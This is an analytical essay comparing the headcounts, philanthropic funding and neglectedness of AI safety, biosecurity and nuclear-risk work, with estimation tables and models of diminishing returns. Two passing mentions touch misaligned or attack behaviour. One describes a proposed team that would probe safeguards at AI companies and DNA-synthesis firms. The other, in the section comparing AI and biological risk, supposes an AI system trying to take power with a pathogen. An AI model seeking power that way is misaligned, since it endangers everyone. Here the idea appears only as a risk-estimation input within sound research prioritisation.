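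US Strategic Command, which plans how the country would fight a nuclear war, also has to consider how to keep a small war from becoming a large one, a problem that the independent field largely ignores. Founders Pledge searched a grants database and found that at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic funding went to anything that would help after the first weapon exploded, such as limiting escalation or feeding survivors. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said he would be surprised if the share was even that high. Since the worst outcomes would come from escalation, a count that left out all war planners would miss some of the people working on the most extreme cases.

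80,000 Hours estimated that 20,000 people work on nuclear risk by dividing the adjusted $1 billion by a salary of $50,000, a method it called crude. But employers have other costs besides salaries, and specialists often earn more than $50,000. The Arms Control Association, a small American non-profit, reported in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that it had a budget of $1.6 million and 11.5 full-time employees, or about $139,000 per person. At that cost, $1 billion would pay for about 7,200 people. Under the staffing assumptions used above for biosecurity, it would pay for 2,000.

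All three results also start from money that 80,000 Hours had already discounted, so they describe an equivalent amount of well-directed work. The number of people with relevant jobs would be much larger. At the other extreme, the 80,000 Hours career guide refers to "several hundred people" who contribute to decisions that affect the risk of nuclear war. It doesn't list them or explain the figure, but it says that most people at the American national laboratories work on designing and maintaining warheads.

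International bodies are easier to classify because they have no weapons. Under the same assumptions as for biosecurity, the CTBTO's budget would support about 250 staff, and the IAEA's budget for safety, security and verification would support roughly 400. The IAEA figure includes many people who work on power station safety.

### MacArthur's decision to leave

The independent field consists of university researchers, think tanks and campaign groups, and depends heavily on a few foundations. Its funding had been shrinking for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count showing that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. After the Cold War, many funders shifted their focus to terrorism and civil wars, and some thought that arms control had stalled. Large foundations such as Ford later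 left the nuclear field, and many organisations turned to governments for money, but government funding also became scarcer.

By the 2010s the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation was one of the two largest nuclear funders still active. It gave $104 million to 87 organisations from 2014, according to the Arms Control Association. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts its nuclear grants at about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, nearly a third of all private funding. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after final grants of about $30 million over three years.

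The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, its own account of the programme, describes the aim as eliminating stockpiles of material that could be used in weapons. A 2020 evaluation found that the foundation's grantees had done a good deal to reduce nuclear risk, partly by keeping diplomatic channels open and contributing to small decreases in the production and storage of such material. But the evaluators saw no clear path to a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025, or to a treaty on weapons material by 2030.

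The Arms Control Association found it puzzling that MacArthur didn't choose a more realistic goal and carry on. The association received a quarter of its budget from the foundation, so it had an obvious interest in the answer, but its question was fair. MacArthur's exit is poor evidence that nuclear risk is intractable, because the foundation's evaluation found that the work was useful and the target was out of reach. Without that finding, the exit of a well-informed funder might look like the case Karnofsky worried about, in which a problem is neglected for good reason.

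### Philanthropic funding before and after

The main source of data on the field's funding is the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question written after MacArthur's announcement, gives these totals from the database.

| Year | Funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
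| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Funding fell by 60 per cent between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur said it was leaving the field. Some of the fall may come from timing, since a few large multi-year grants could inflate the total for the year in which a foundation awards them. Foundations can also report late, which would make the most recent total too low. The category is also loosely defined, and its largest grant was at one time a US government agency's payment for storing spent reactor fuel in Maryland.

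Toma, using the same database, reported average funding of $47 million a year and expected MacArthur's exit to reduce it by only about $5 million, to $42 million. MacArthur had been giving $15 million a year, and Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder concerned with future generations, planned to give around $10 million. But the average included the peak years, and the 2021 total was already $15 million below the $42 million forecast while MacArthur was still making grants.

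Most later estimates are lower. According to a Founders Pledge report cited by 80,000 Hours, annual funding fell from around $50 million to around $35 million. In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* (2026), Gross gives a range of $40 million to $50 million, of which MacArthur had provided about 30 per cent. Gross's figures are so close to Toma's that they probably describe the years before the exit.

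Grant announcements give a rough check on the level of funding in 2025 and early 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest private funder, awarded $3.2 million to seven organisations in October 2025 (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). In January 2026 it announced another 20 grants, worth $8.2 million (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). On the same day, a consortium of funders that Carnegie organises announced $5.44 million for 12 projects. About $3 million of that was already included in Carnegie's $8.2 million. The foundation Ploughshares made $3.1 million in grants in the year to June 2025 (*Steadfast in a Fractured World*, 2025).

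3.2 + 8.2 + 5.4 − 3.0 + 3.1 ≈ $17 million

This sum leaves out smaller foundations and whatever the consortium's other members give separately. If Longview gave the full $10 million it had planned, all of it outside the consortium, the sum would reach $27 million. About $30 million a year is therefore plausible, but $40 million or more would require a lot of funding that doesn't appear in these announcements.

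A new consortium of philanthropic funders is the main attempt to bring in new money. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million to launch it, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. The other initial funders were Founders Pledge, Longview, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation joined in January 2026. If the consortium spends the $10.2 million over two years, it will provide $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give annually. Some of the consortium's money would probably have gone to nuclear work anyway.

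Demand for the money far exceeds supply. Nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), so about one in 40 succeeded. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but the promising ones were worth over $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, and the consortium funded 8 per cent of that amount. A second call, offering grants of up to $1 million, closed on 29 May 2026, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

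Ploughshares is drawing on its reserves. In its 2025 financial year, it spent $7.5 million against income of $5.1 million, even after cutting its main grants from $4.1 million to $2.8 million. It said philanthropic support was declining across the field.

With so few funders, whether an activity continues can depend on a small grant. According to Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, the only bilateral US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues was close to collapse until the charity gave $200,000 to the think tank that ran it. This example comes from a fundraising appeal, so it is probably one of the charity's best.

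### Who works in the independent field

Drawing on long experience, Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, divided the community in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* into academics interested in policy, activists working with the public or Congress, and "wonkish NGOs". A December 2021 survey, published in Ploughshares Fund's *Evolving the Field* (2022), found a similar mix. About a third of the 158 respondents worked for advocacy groups, a third at think tanks, and an eighth each in universities and philanthropy. Eighty-six per cent were in the United States and 2 per cent in Asia.

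The respondents were not a representative sample. Nearly half held senior positions, which suggests that junior staff were less likely to hear about the survey or answer it. Because an American foundation ran the survey, the results also can't show how many specialists work in China, India or Pakistan, three of the countries whose decisions matter most.

Two thirds of respondents named dwindling funding as the field's most serious challenge. Competition between organisations, the lack of a mass movement for arms control, and attachment to old ideas were each named by between 35 and 40 per cent. Women were more than twice as likely as men to name attachment to old ideas, at 46 per cent against 21 per cent. N Square's *Greater Than*, based on interviews with 72 nuclear specialists in Washington in 2019, also covered barriers to new ideas and what the work is like day to day.

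The evidence on why people leave is thin. For the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), evaluators interviewed 68 people over 20 months. A few grantees told them that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. Nobody seems to have counted the people who left or compared their reasons with those of people who stayed.

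New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Inspections under New START and its predecessors trained generations of specialists, and Gross expects the treaty's end to worsen the shortage of experts. Age is also a problem on the government side, where around 40 per cent of NNSA employees were eligible for retirement, according to a 2019 article cited by 80,000 Hours.

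### A rough headcount

Nobody has published a direct count of the independent field. The best starting point is 80,000 Hours' figure of about 70 full-time equivalents at three of the largest non-governmental organisations: the Arms Control Association, Ploughshares and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. 80,000 Hours also guesses that there are 30 people in the effective altruism community. The total of 100 is almost certainly too low because it leaves out most university groups and the nuclear programmes of large think tanks.

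Funding gives a second estimate of headcount. The Arms Control Association's cost per employee was about $139,000. Ploughshares lists 14 staff and spent $4.35 million on everything except grants, or about $311,000 each. At those costs, $30 million a year in philanthropy would support between 96 and 216 people. Organisations also receive money from governments, universities and small donors. If we assume, without data, that philanthropy paid for half the work, the range would be about 190 to 430.

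A third estimate uses the number of organisations. MacArthur funded 87, and most of the large think tanks and universities among them probably have only a small nuclear programme. If the organisations average three to eight people each, which is also a guess, the total is 260 to 700 people.

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Known staff | 70 + 30 | 100 |
| Funding | $30 million ÷ half the cost per person | 190–430 |
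| Organisations | 87 × 3 to 8 | 260–700 |

A reasonable range is 200 to 700 people, with a central estimate of about 350. The upper end is less likely than it was in 2020, because some of the 87 organisations may have closed their nuclear programmes since MacArthur left. But every method relies mainly on American organisations and funders, so the worldwide number could be higher.

The figure of 350 is closest to an organisational count. Many of the 350 work on test-ban treaties, compensation for people harmed by nuclear tests, or keeping weapons from new states, and only some focus on war between major powers. If staff are distributed like the grants that Founders Pledge examined, at most a dozen work on what to do after the first weapon explodes.

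## The three fields side by side

The estimate of 350 people in the independent nuclear field isn't directly comparable with McAleese's 1,100 for AI safety or Bakerlee's 160 for biosecurity, because each estimate is based on a different rule about whom to include. The table below groups the figures by rule. "Published" figures are estimates that someone has put forward, and "reconstructed" figures are calculated from published ones with at least one guess added.

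| | AI | Biological risk | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: full-time on the worst case | 350–840, middle 580 (reconstructed) | About 160 (published) | Unknown |
| Organisational: staff of organisations in the field | 1,100 (published) | About 1,200 (reconstructed) | 200–700, middle 350 (reconstructed) |
| Broad: everyone whose work bears on the risk | A few thousand (published) | About 150,000 (reconstructed) | About 20,000 (reconstructed) |

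The broad figures for biological and nuclear risk come from spending. They are based on the earlier assumption that half the money pays for staff at $250,000 each. The corrected $70 billion to $85 billion a year for outbreaks would then support 140,000 to 170,000 people, and the $10 billion for nuclear risk would support 20,000. 80,000 Hours also estimated 20,000 for nuclear risk, but the match is a coincidence because it used a tenth of the money and a much lower cost per person. The biological figure is especially rough because much of that money buys vaccines and equipment. If only a tenth paid for staff, the figure would be about 30,000 people.

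The narrow nuclear cell is empty because nuclear specialists rarely group themselves by the severity of the war they are trying to prevent. Someone who works on communication between Washington and Moscow is trying to prevent both a single nuclear strike and an all-out exchange. The number could be a dozen or most of the 350, depending on whether it includes such people.

AI safety probably has the most people under the narrow definition but clearly has the fewest under the broad one. Using one definition for AI and the other for biosecurity can therefore produce almost any ranking.

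### Setting 1,100 against 160

People are most likely to compare the figures of 1,100 and 160, which make AI safety look seven times as large as the effort against the worst biological risks. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* (Bakerlee, 2026) compares its 160 people with "something like 200+ organizations" in AI safety, though only as one point of comparison. This comparison is looser because it mixes people with organisations, but it suggests that McAleese's list of about 115 organisations is incomplete. If the other 85 or so had five people each, they would add about 425 people to McAleese's total.

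McAleese's total of 1,100 has to be reduced before it can be compared with Bakerlee's number, because Bakerlee's rules would exclude most staff of institutes with a wider purpose. Five of McAleese's non-technical entries are clearly such institutes: the European AI Office (50 people), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20), and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute (15 each). Removing all their staff leaves 375 of the 500 non-technical staff.

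Nobody has published the share of the remaining people who would qualify, so the percentages below are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 604 technical staff who qualify | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Share of the other 375 non-technical staff who qualify | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| People | 350 | 580 | 840 |
| Multiple of Bakerlee's 160 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

In the middle case, the AI figure falls by nearly half. Hilton's 2022 work is a reason to expect a smaller fall. He also tried to count only people working directly on existential risk, and he cut McAleese's list of that year by just 4 per cent, from 363 to 348. But that list contained far fewer people at broad policy institutes, and Hilton accepted part-time work that Bakerlee would exclude.

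McAleese's list is also several months older than Bakerlee's count. Half a year's growth at 29 to 40 per cent a year would raise 580 to about 670, or a little over four times 160. The people McAleese missed in companies and universities would raise the total further, if they work on existential risk full-time. Four to one seems a reasonable guess, and seven to one is probably too high.

The other way to fix the comparison is to count biosecurity more broadly. The AI safety organisations in McAleese's count have just under ten relevant people each on average. At ten each, the 120 organisations in the biosecurity.world database would employ 1,200 people, slightly more than AI safety's 1,100. An average taken from AI safety could easily be wrong by a factor of two for biosecurity, and the database's inclusion criteria may be stricter or looser than McAleese's. Still, there is no good evidence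 that AI safety is the larger field when both counts include organisations with broad aims.

*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* repeats Bakerlee's estimate and adds that potentially fewer than 30 people work specifically on defence in depth: protective equipment, safer buildings, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. The fellowship planned a first cohort of at least 20, which would be a large addition to a group of 30. Because the figure of 30 covers only one approach to biological risk, it should be compared with one approach to AI risk, such as the 100 people McAleese lists under testing models, rather than with the whole field.

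### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in both AI safety and biosecurity, published its totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it gave just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025.

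Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers the rest of AI safety philanthropy. Manifund, a platform for public grant applications, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. The totals are about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. They count some money twice because funders give to each other, though Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture.

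The 2026 total is less certain than the 2025 one. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. By June the foundation had spoken of finalising just over $130 million in grants, and by November it had not published a list. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and it directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The philanthropic group Macroscopic may give up to $100 million, but that covers all its interests, including animal welfare, and it gave $30 million to AI safety the year before. The Astralis Foundation had raised just over $60 million of a planned $100 million by August. Using the lower figure for each of these four funders reduces the total by $370 million, to about $1.5 billion.

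The $1.5 billion is the total committed in 2026, which is more than a year's work costs because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. If the average grant covered two years, the 2026 commitments would pay for about $750 million of work a year.

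Biosecurity has no similar bulletin, so the total has to be estimated by scaling up its main funder's giving. According to Conrad K's *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, Coefficient Giving supplied about $30 million of the $38 million that foundations gave to work specific to GCBRs. If its share has stayed at 79 per cent, foundations gave about $80 million in 2025 and at least $190 million in 2026. Other funders' giving may have grown faster or slower than Coefficient Giving's, but one data point is consistent with their share being small. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* examined the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, recommended in 2025. Biosecurity's share was 7 per cent of $34 million, or about $2.4 million, compared with 86 per cent for AI.

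| | AI safety | GCBR-specific work | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | About $570 million | About $80 million | About $30 million |
| Philanthropy, 2026 | $1.5–1.85 billion | At least $190 million | No total for the year |
| Governments, recent years | Unknown | No separate figure; $40–54 billion for all biosecurity | About $10 billion |

The fields rank differently by funding and by headcount. Foundations gave more than twice as much to GCBR work as to nuclear risk in 2025, yet the nuclear field has about 350 people and the GCBR field 160. Part of this difference comes from definitions, since 350 is an organisational count. If biosecurity were counted as 1,200 people, it would lead on both measures, but the $80 million budget wouldn't match that headcount because it covers only work aimed at catastrophes.

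Another part of the difference in funding per person is probably real. Philanthropic funding works out to about $500,000 per person in the narrow biological field and $86,000 in the nuclear one. Biosecurity grants can pay for physical goods. One grantee, ProEquip, is working to stockpile respirators for essential workers in the United States. Nuclear think tanks mostly pay salaries, and many also get income from governments and universities.

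Including government money changes the order of the three fields again. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes opened in several countries. It also found about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. The philanthropic totals therefore leave out a large part of the field's resources. But if governments had only matched the $570 million that philanthropists gave in 2025, AI safety would have had about $1.1 billion, roughly a ninth of what governments spend on nuclear risk.

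Spending on AI safety is also growing much faster than staff. Expected philanthropy in 2026 is about three times the 2025 level, whereas headcount has been growing by 29 to 40 per cent a year. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries, neither of which adds people. Anyone who estimated the size of the field from its budget would therefore overestimate how much its staff has grown so far.

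### People and money counted in both fields

AI and biosecurity overlap because one of the main fears about AI is that it will help someone make a biological weapon. Two of Bakerlee's ten projects belong to both fields. In one, a permanent team would try to get past the safeguards at AI companies and at firms that make DNA to order. In the other, specialists would show policymakers how current models can help someone design a pathogen. Someone doing either job could appear in McAleese's count, Bakerlee's, or both.

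In a comment on his *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) said his impression was that more than 60 per cent of the effective altruism community's resources for catastrophic risk went to AI safety or to problems that follow from AI. He gave the example of biosecurity specialists focusing on the overlap between AI and biosecurity. Under this definition, some biosecurity work counts as AI work, so adding a separate biosecurity total would count it twice.

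If a fifth of Bakerlee's 160 people, or 32, also appear in the narrow AI count, the combined total of the two narrow counts would fall from 740 to 708, or about 4%. The one-fifth share matches the two projects in ten but is otherwise a guess. Assigning those 32 people to AI alone would reduce the biological field to 128. Double counting therefore affects the biological count much more than the AI count or the combined total.

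The same thing happens with money. Manifund counts the OpenAI Foundation's whole "AI resilience" programme as AI safety, though one of the programme's four areas is resilience to biological threats. The foundation is funding work by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to shorten the time between taking a sample and finding a new pathogen in it, according to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*. If a quarter of the expected $250 million went to biology, counting that share as biosecurity would raise the biosecurity total by about a third, from $190 million to just over $250 million, and lower the AI safety total by 3 or 4 per cent.

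Some projects are hard to assign to either AI risk or biosecurity. University of Virginia researchers will use a $3.4 million Hewlett Foundation grant to examine how well AI models' benchmark scores track real capabilities in a biology laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). The study tests AI models, but its subject is biological risk. Scientific American reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has programmes on nuclear and biological risk, received part of a $1 million round of OpenAI grants for work on AI and biological weapons. A careless count by organisation could include its staff in all three fields.

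The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab is easier to classify. It will use AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines, according to *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (Moon, 2026). Since the lab uses AI as a tool against disease, it belongs under biosecurity. A keyword search would probably file it under AI as well, and any automatic sorting of grants could make the same mistake. Manifund's funding database, Trace, had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety money by November 2026, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the database's cause labels and that they may be wrong.

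The simplest way to avoid double counting is to split each person or grant between fields so that the shares add up to one. A researcher who tests whether models can help design a virus would then count as half in AI and half in biosecurity. This gives a correct total for the two fields together, but someone who wants to know how many people could advise on AI and biological weapons needs to count each such researcher as one person.

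### Conservation, climate and asteroids

80,000 Hours compares the AI field with the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. This is fairer than comparing 1,100 with 160, because both counts are broad. But it doesn't show how AI compares with work on the worst environmental outcomes, because the charity's staff include people who manage land and raise money, and few of them can be working on threats to civilisation. A narrow count of conservation might be smaller than the narrow count of AI safety.

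For comparison with climate change, the UK had an estimated 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023, according to its Office for National Statistics. That is about 630 times McAleese's worldwide figure for AI safety. But the office counted jobs by industry, so an accountant at a wind-farm company has a green job. Most of the people counted are building, selling or running something that customers pay for. Nobody has counted the nearest equivalent in AI, which would be everyone employed to make AI products reliable and secure, including content moderators and ordinary software testers.

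The green-jobs figure shows how many people a country can employ on a problem once the solutions exist and there is a market for them, but it is weak evidence that AI safety research is unusually small. Showing that would require the number of people studying extreme climate outcomes or working to prevent them, which can't be worked out from an official total for green jobs.

Planetary defence, the effort to find and deflect asteroids that could hit the Earth, has a much clearer boundary because NASA gives it a separate budget line. NASA requested about $250 million for it for the 2024 financial year, including about $210 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids. At the staffing rate used above, $250 million would support about 500 people, but the real number is probably lower because a telescope needs more spending on hardware. Philanthropists alone committed more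 than twice the $250 million to AI safety in 2025, so AI safety isn't small compared with every other field concerned with catastrophe.

Hardly anyone disputes that asteroid surveys are work on asteroid risk, or thinks they make impacts more likely. But a narrow count would still be lower than the budget suggests, because NEO Surveyor will mainly look for smaller asteroids that could devastate a city or a region. Astronomers have already found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe.

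## From headcount to neglectedness

People compare the sizes of these fields mainly because they expect one more person to do more good in a small field than in a large one. How much more depends on how quickly returns fall as a field grows, and nobody seems to have measured that for AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear risk.

### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by one more person into scale, solvability (another name for tractability) and neglectedness:

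scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person, because the other terms cancel. You can calculate neglectedness from a headcount alone. If N people work on a problem, one more increases the total by 1/N, which is 0.25 per cent in a field of 400 and 0.09 per cent in a field of 1,100.

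The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that any quantity would cancel in this way, even the number of dragons in a fantasy novel. That's correct, so the formula alone can't show that small fields are better. A small field might also have low solvability, which could exactly offset the advantage of being small. The value of one more person falls in proportion to 1/N only if every doubling of the field solves the same amount of the problem, whether it grows from 100 people to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

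Logarithmic returns have this property. If the good done by a field of N people is

V = k ln N + a constant

where k combines scale and solvability, then one more person adds

dV/dN = k/N

So inferring a high value per person from a low headcount assumes that k is the same in the fields compared and that the logarithm is roughly the right curve.

### The case for logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the fullest argument for this at the Future of Humanity Institute.

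He began with a single problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt assumes that people solve the problem completely once their total work reaches some threshold, and not at all before then. Nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. If it is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a low value x and a high value y, the chance of success by the time people have done z units of work is

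ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose the threshold lies between 1,000 and a million person-years (invented figures). Each doubling then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years helps as much as going from 500,000 to a million.

Years of failure also show that the threshold is higher than the work done so far. Given that, the chance that one more person-year solves the problem in this example is about 1 in 22,000 after 4,000 person-years and 1 in 129,000 after 40,000. Ten times as much past work makes the next person-year about six times less likely to succeed, so a strict 1/N rule, which implies a tenfold drop, is somewhat too steep here. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) connected this kind of model to the three-factor formula.

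Cotton-Barratt makes a separate argument for research fields, which contain many problems. A field might have ten problems that take a year each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred, with benefits unrelated to difficulty. If people start with the easiest, the first batch takes 10 years of work, the next 100 and the last 1,000, but each batch does about the same amount of good. Returns fall a little more slowly if people work on all the problems at once. In one of his spreadsheet models, doubling resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. With more problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

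This argument fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others, and it may not hold at the very beginning or end of a field. Some people would say that AI safety is at an early stage and still needs one big discovery.

Some historical evidence suggests that returns to research are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. American drug approvals show a similar pattern, though other causes may contribute. But Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship only in mature fields. In new fields, the number of first-rate contributors rose with the square root of the total. Cotton-Barratt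 wasn't sure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress, but AI safety is a new field, so square-root returns are a reasonable assumption to consider alongside logarithmic ones.

| People in the field | Value of one more person, logarithmic returns | Value of one more person, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,100 | 36% | 60% |
| 3,000 | 13% | 37% |

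The fall to 36 per cent overstates the change between 2022 and 2025 if the earlier count missed people. The fall to 13 per cent comes mostly from changing who is counted. Switching from a list of organisations to a broad estimate doesn't mean new people have joined, so it can't have cut the real value of one more researcher by nearly two thirds. That value is lower than an estimate based on the list only to the extent that the list left out people doing useful work.

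Cotton-Barratt's models also use the total work done to date, whereas a headcount covers only current staff. The difference doesn't matter in a field that has always grown by the same percentage each year, because past work is then a fixed multiple of current staff. If AI safety has grown by 30 per cent a year, its current staff of 1,100 implies about 4,200 person-years of work so far. The independent nuclear field has about a third as many staff but is much older. If it had averaged 350 people for 40 years, it would have done 14,000 person-years of work, over three times as much as AI safety. Unless most of that older work is now useless, a headcount makes nuclear risk look more neglected than it is.

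### Snyder-Beattie's comparison of AI and biology

Snyder-Beattie reasoned this way when Wiblin asked why he had chosen biosecurity. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent in our lifetimes. He said tractability and neglectedness could still favour biology even if the chance of extinction from AI were 30 per cent, a figure he used as an illustration and not as his own estimate.

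With equal tractability and logarithmic returns, the value of one more person in AI relative to one more in biology is

(AI risk ÷ biological risk) × (people in biology ÷ people in AI)

The table below applies this to several pairs of headcounts from the comparison of the three fields. The last column gives the level of AI risk at which one more person would be worth the same in either field.

| People in AI | People in biology | Relative value of AI work, 30% AI risk | Relative value of AI work, 3% AI risk | Break-even AI risk |
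|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 (narrow) | 160 (narrow) | 2.8–8.3 | 0.3–0.8 | 4–11% |
| 1,100 (organisational) | 160 (narrow) | 1.5–4.4 | 0.15–0.44 | 7–21% |
| 3,000 (broad) | 160 (narrow) | 0.5–1.6 | 0.05–0.16 | 19–56% |
| 1,100 (organisational) | 1,200 (organisational) | 11–33 | 1.1–3.3 | 0.9–2.8% |

At a 30 per cent AI risk, biology can rank above AI only in the row that compares a broad count for AI with a narrow count for biology, which is the least fair of the four comparisons. 80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and many of the 3,000 people in the broad AI count work on risks other than extinction. At 3 per cent, biology ranks higher with the narrow counts and AI ranks higher with the organisational ones, so the ranking depends on the definition even when it is the same for both fields.

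How returns diminish as more people join a field matters about as much. With square-root returns, the same constant in both fields and again the 30 per cent risk, AI work would be worth 3.8 to 11 times as much per person if 1,100 people work on it, and 2.3 to 6.9 times as much if 3,000 do. AI then stays ahead in every row at that level of risk.

Taking money into account hardly changes the relative size of AI safety and catastrophic biological risk. In its scoring table, 80,000 Hours treats $100,000 a year as equivalent to one full-time worker, and it tells readers to use whichever measure makes the field look more crowded. At that rate, philanthropic spending in 2025 was equivalent to 5,700 people in AI safety and 800 in catastrophic biological risk. The ratio is 7.1, compared with 6.9 for the headcounts of 1,100 and 160.

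A reader of *Against neglectedness* suggested combining money and people by multiplying their square roots, to capture cases where new funding makes each extra worker more valuable. Under logarithmic returns, this doesn't work:

ln √(F × T) = ½ ln F + ½ ln T

where F is funding and T is the number of people. The value of one more person still depends only on T. If progress were instead proportional to the combined resources, tripling the funding while staff grew by 35 per cent would raise the value of one more person by about half. AI safety's funding and staff may have grown at roughly those rates in 2026, so a logarithmic model could be missing a real increase.

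Snyder-Beattie would be least likely to accept the assumption of equal tractability, since he considers biology "very tractable". Part of his plan is to stockpile reusable respirators, which he thinks would cost $10 each to make and last 20 years in storage. Philanthropists could buy essential workers 30 million of them for about $300 million. At that price, each respirator costs the same, so this part of the plan has roughly constant returns until every essential worker has one. Cotton-Barratt's argument doesn't apply to such work, because it covers one-off problems of unknown difficulty, not known tasks that people repeat.

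The result for 1,100 people would reverse if biology were only 1.5 to 4.4 times as tractable as AI. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the problems people choose to analyse differ in tractability by a factor of 100 to 1,000, a narrower range than 80,000 Hours' scoring allows for. Even within that range, a fourfold difference would be unremarkable.

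The two risks also overlap. An AI system trying to take power might use a pathogen, and respirators would protect people from that too. If such attacks made up 3 percentage points of the 30 per cent (an invented share) and weren't already counted in Snyder-Beattie's estimate, biosecurity would address a risk of 4 to 6 per cent. With 1,100 people in the field, AI work would then be worth 0.7 to 1.1 times as much per person as biosecurity work.

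### Increasing returns

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) points out that a headcount is only a proxy for whether good opportunities remain, which is what people want to know. Inferring the remaining opportunities from a headcount requires a returns curve, and these curves differ in scale and shape between fields.

Very small fields may have increasing returns. *A cause can be too neglected* makes this argument using the welfare of baitfish, a problem that seemingly nobody worked on. The first people to take up such a problem have no earlier research to build on and no experienced colleagues. They must also persuade donors to care about a problem they have never heard of. Until someone has done this groundwork, the next person may achieve more than the last one did. Feng argues more generally that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first,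 then rapidly, then levelling off.

*A cause can be too neglected* replies that early work also shows how promising a cause is, and that this information can be worth more than the set-up costs. 80,000 Hours agrees, and thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. Much of the set-up work in AI safety is also already done. One commenter on the post thought the field was still at the stage where extra work achieves little, because nobody was building anything like a dangerous system and papers could only inform other papers. Researchers can now test and monitor models that companies are selling.

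The objection is stronger for work on mirror life, which has ten full-time people. The three-factor formula gives adding a tenth person there a neglectedness score seven times that of adding a 70th person elsewhere, but a funder might get much better results by hiring ten people together than by adding one. Another commenter therefore suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size instead of for a single extra person.

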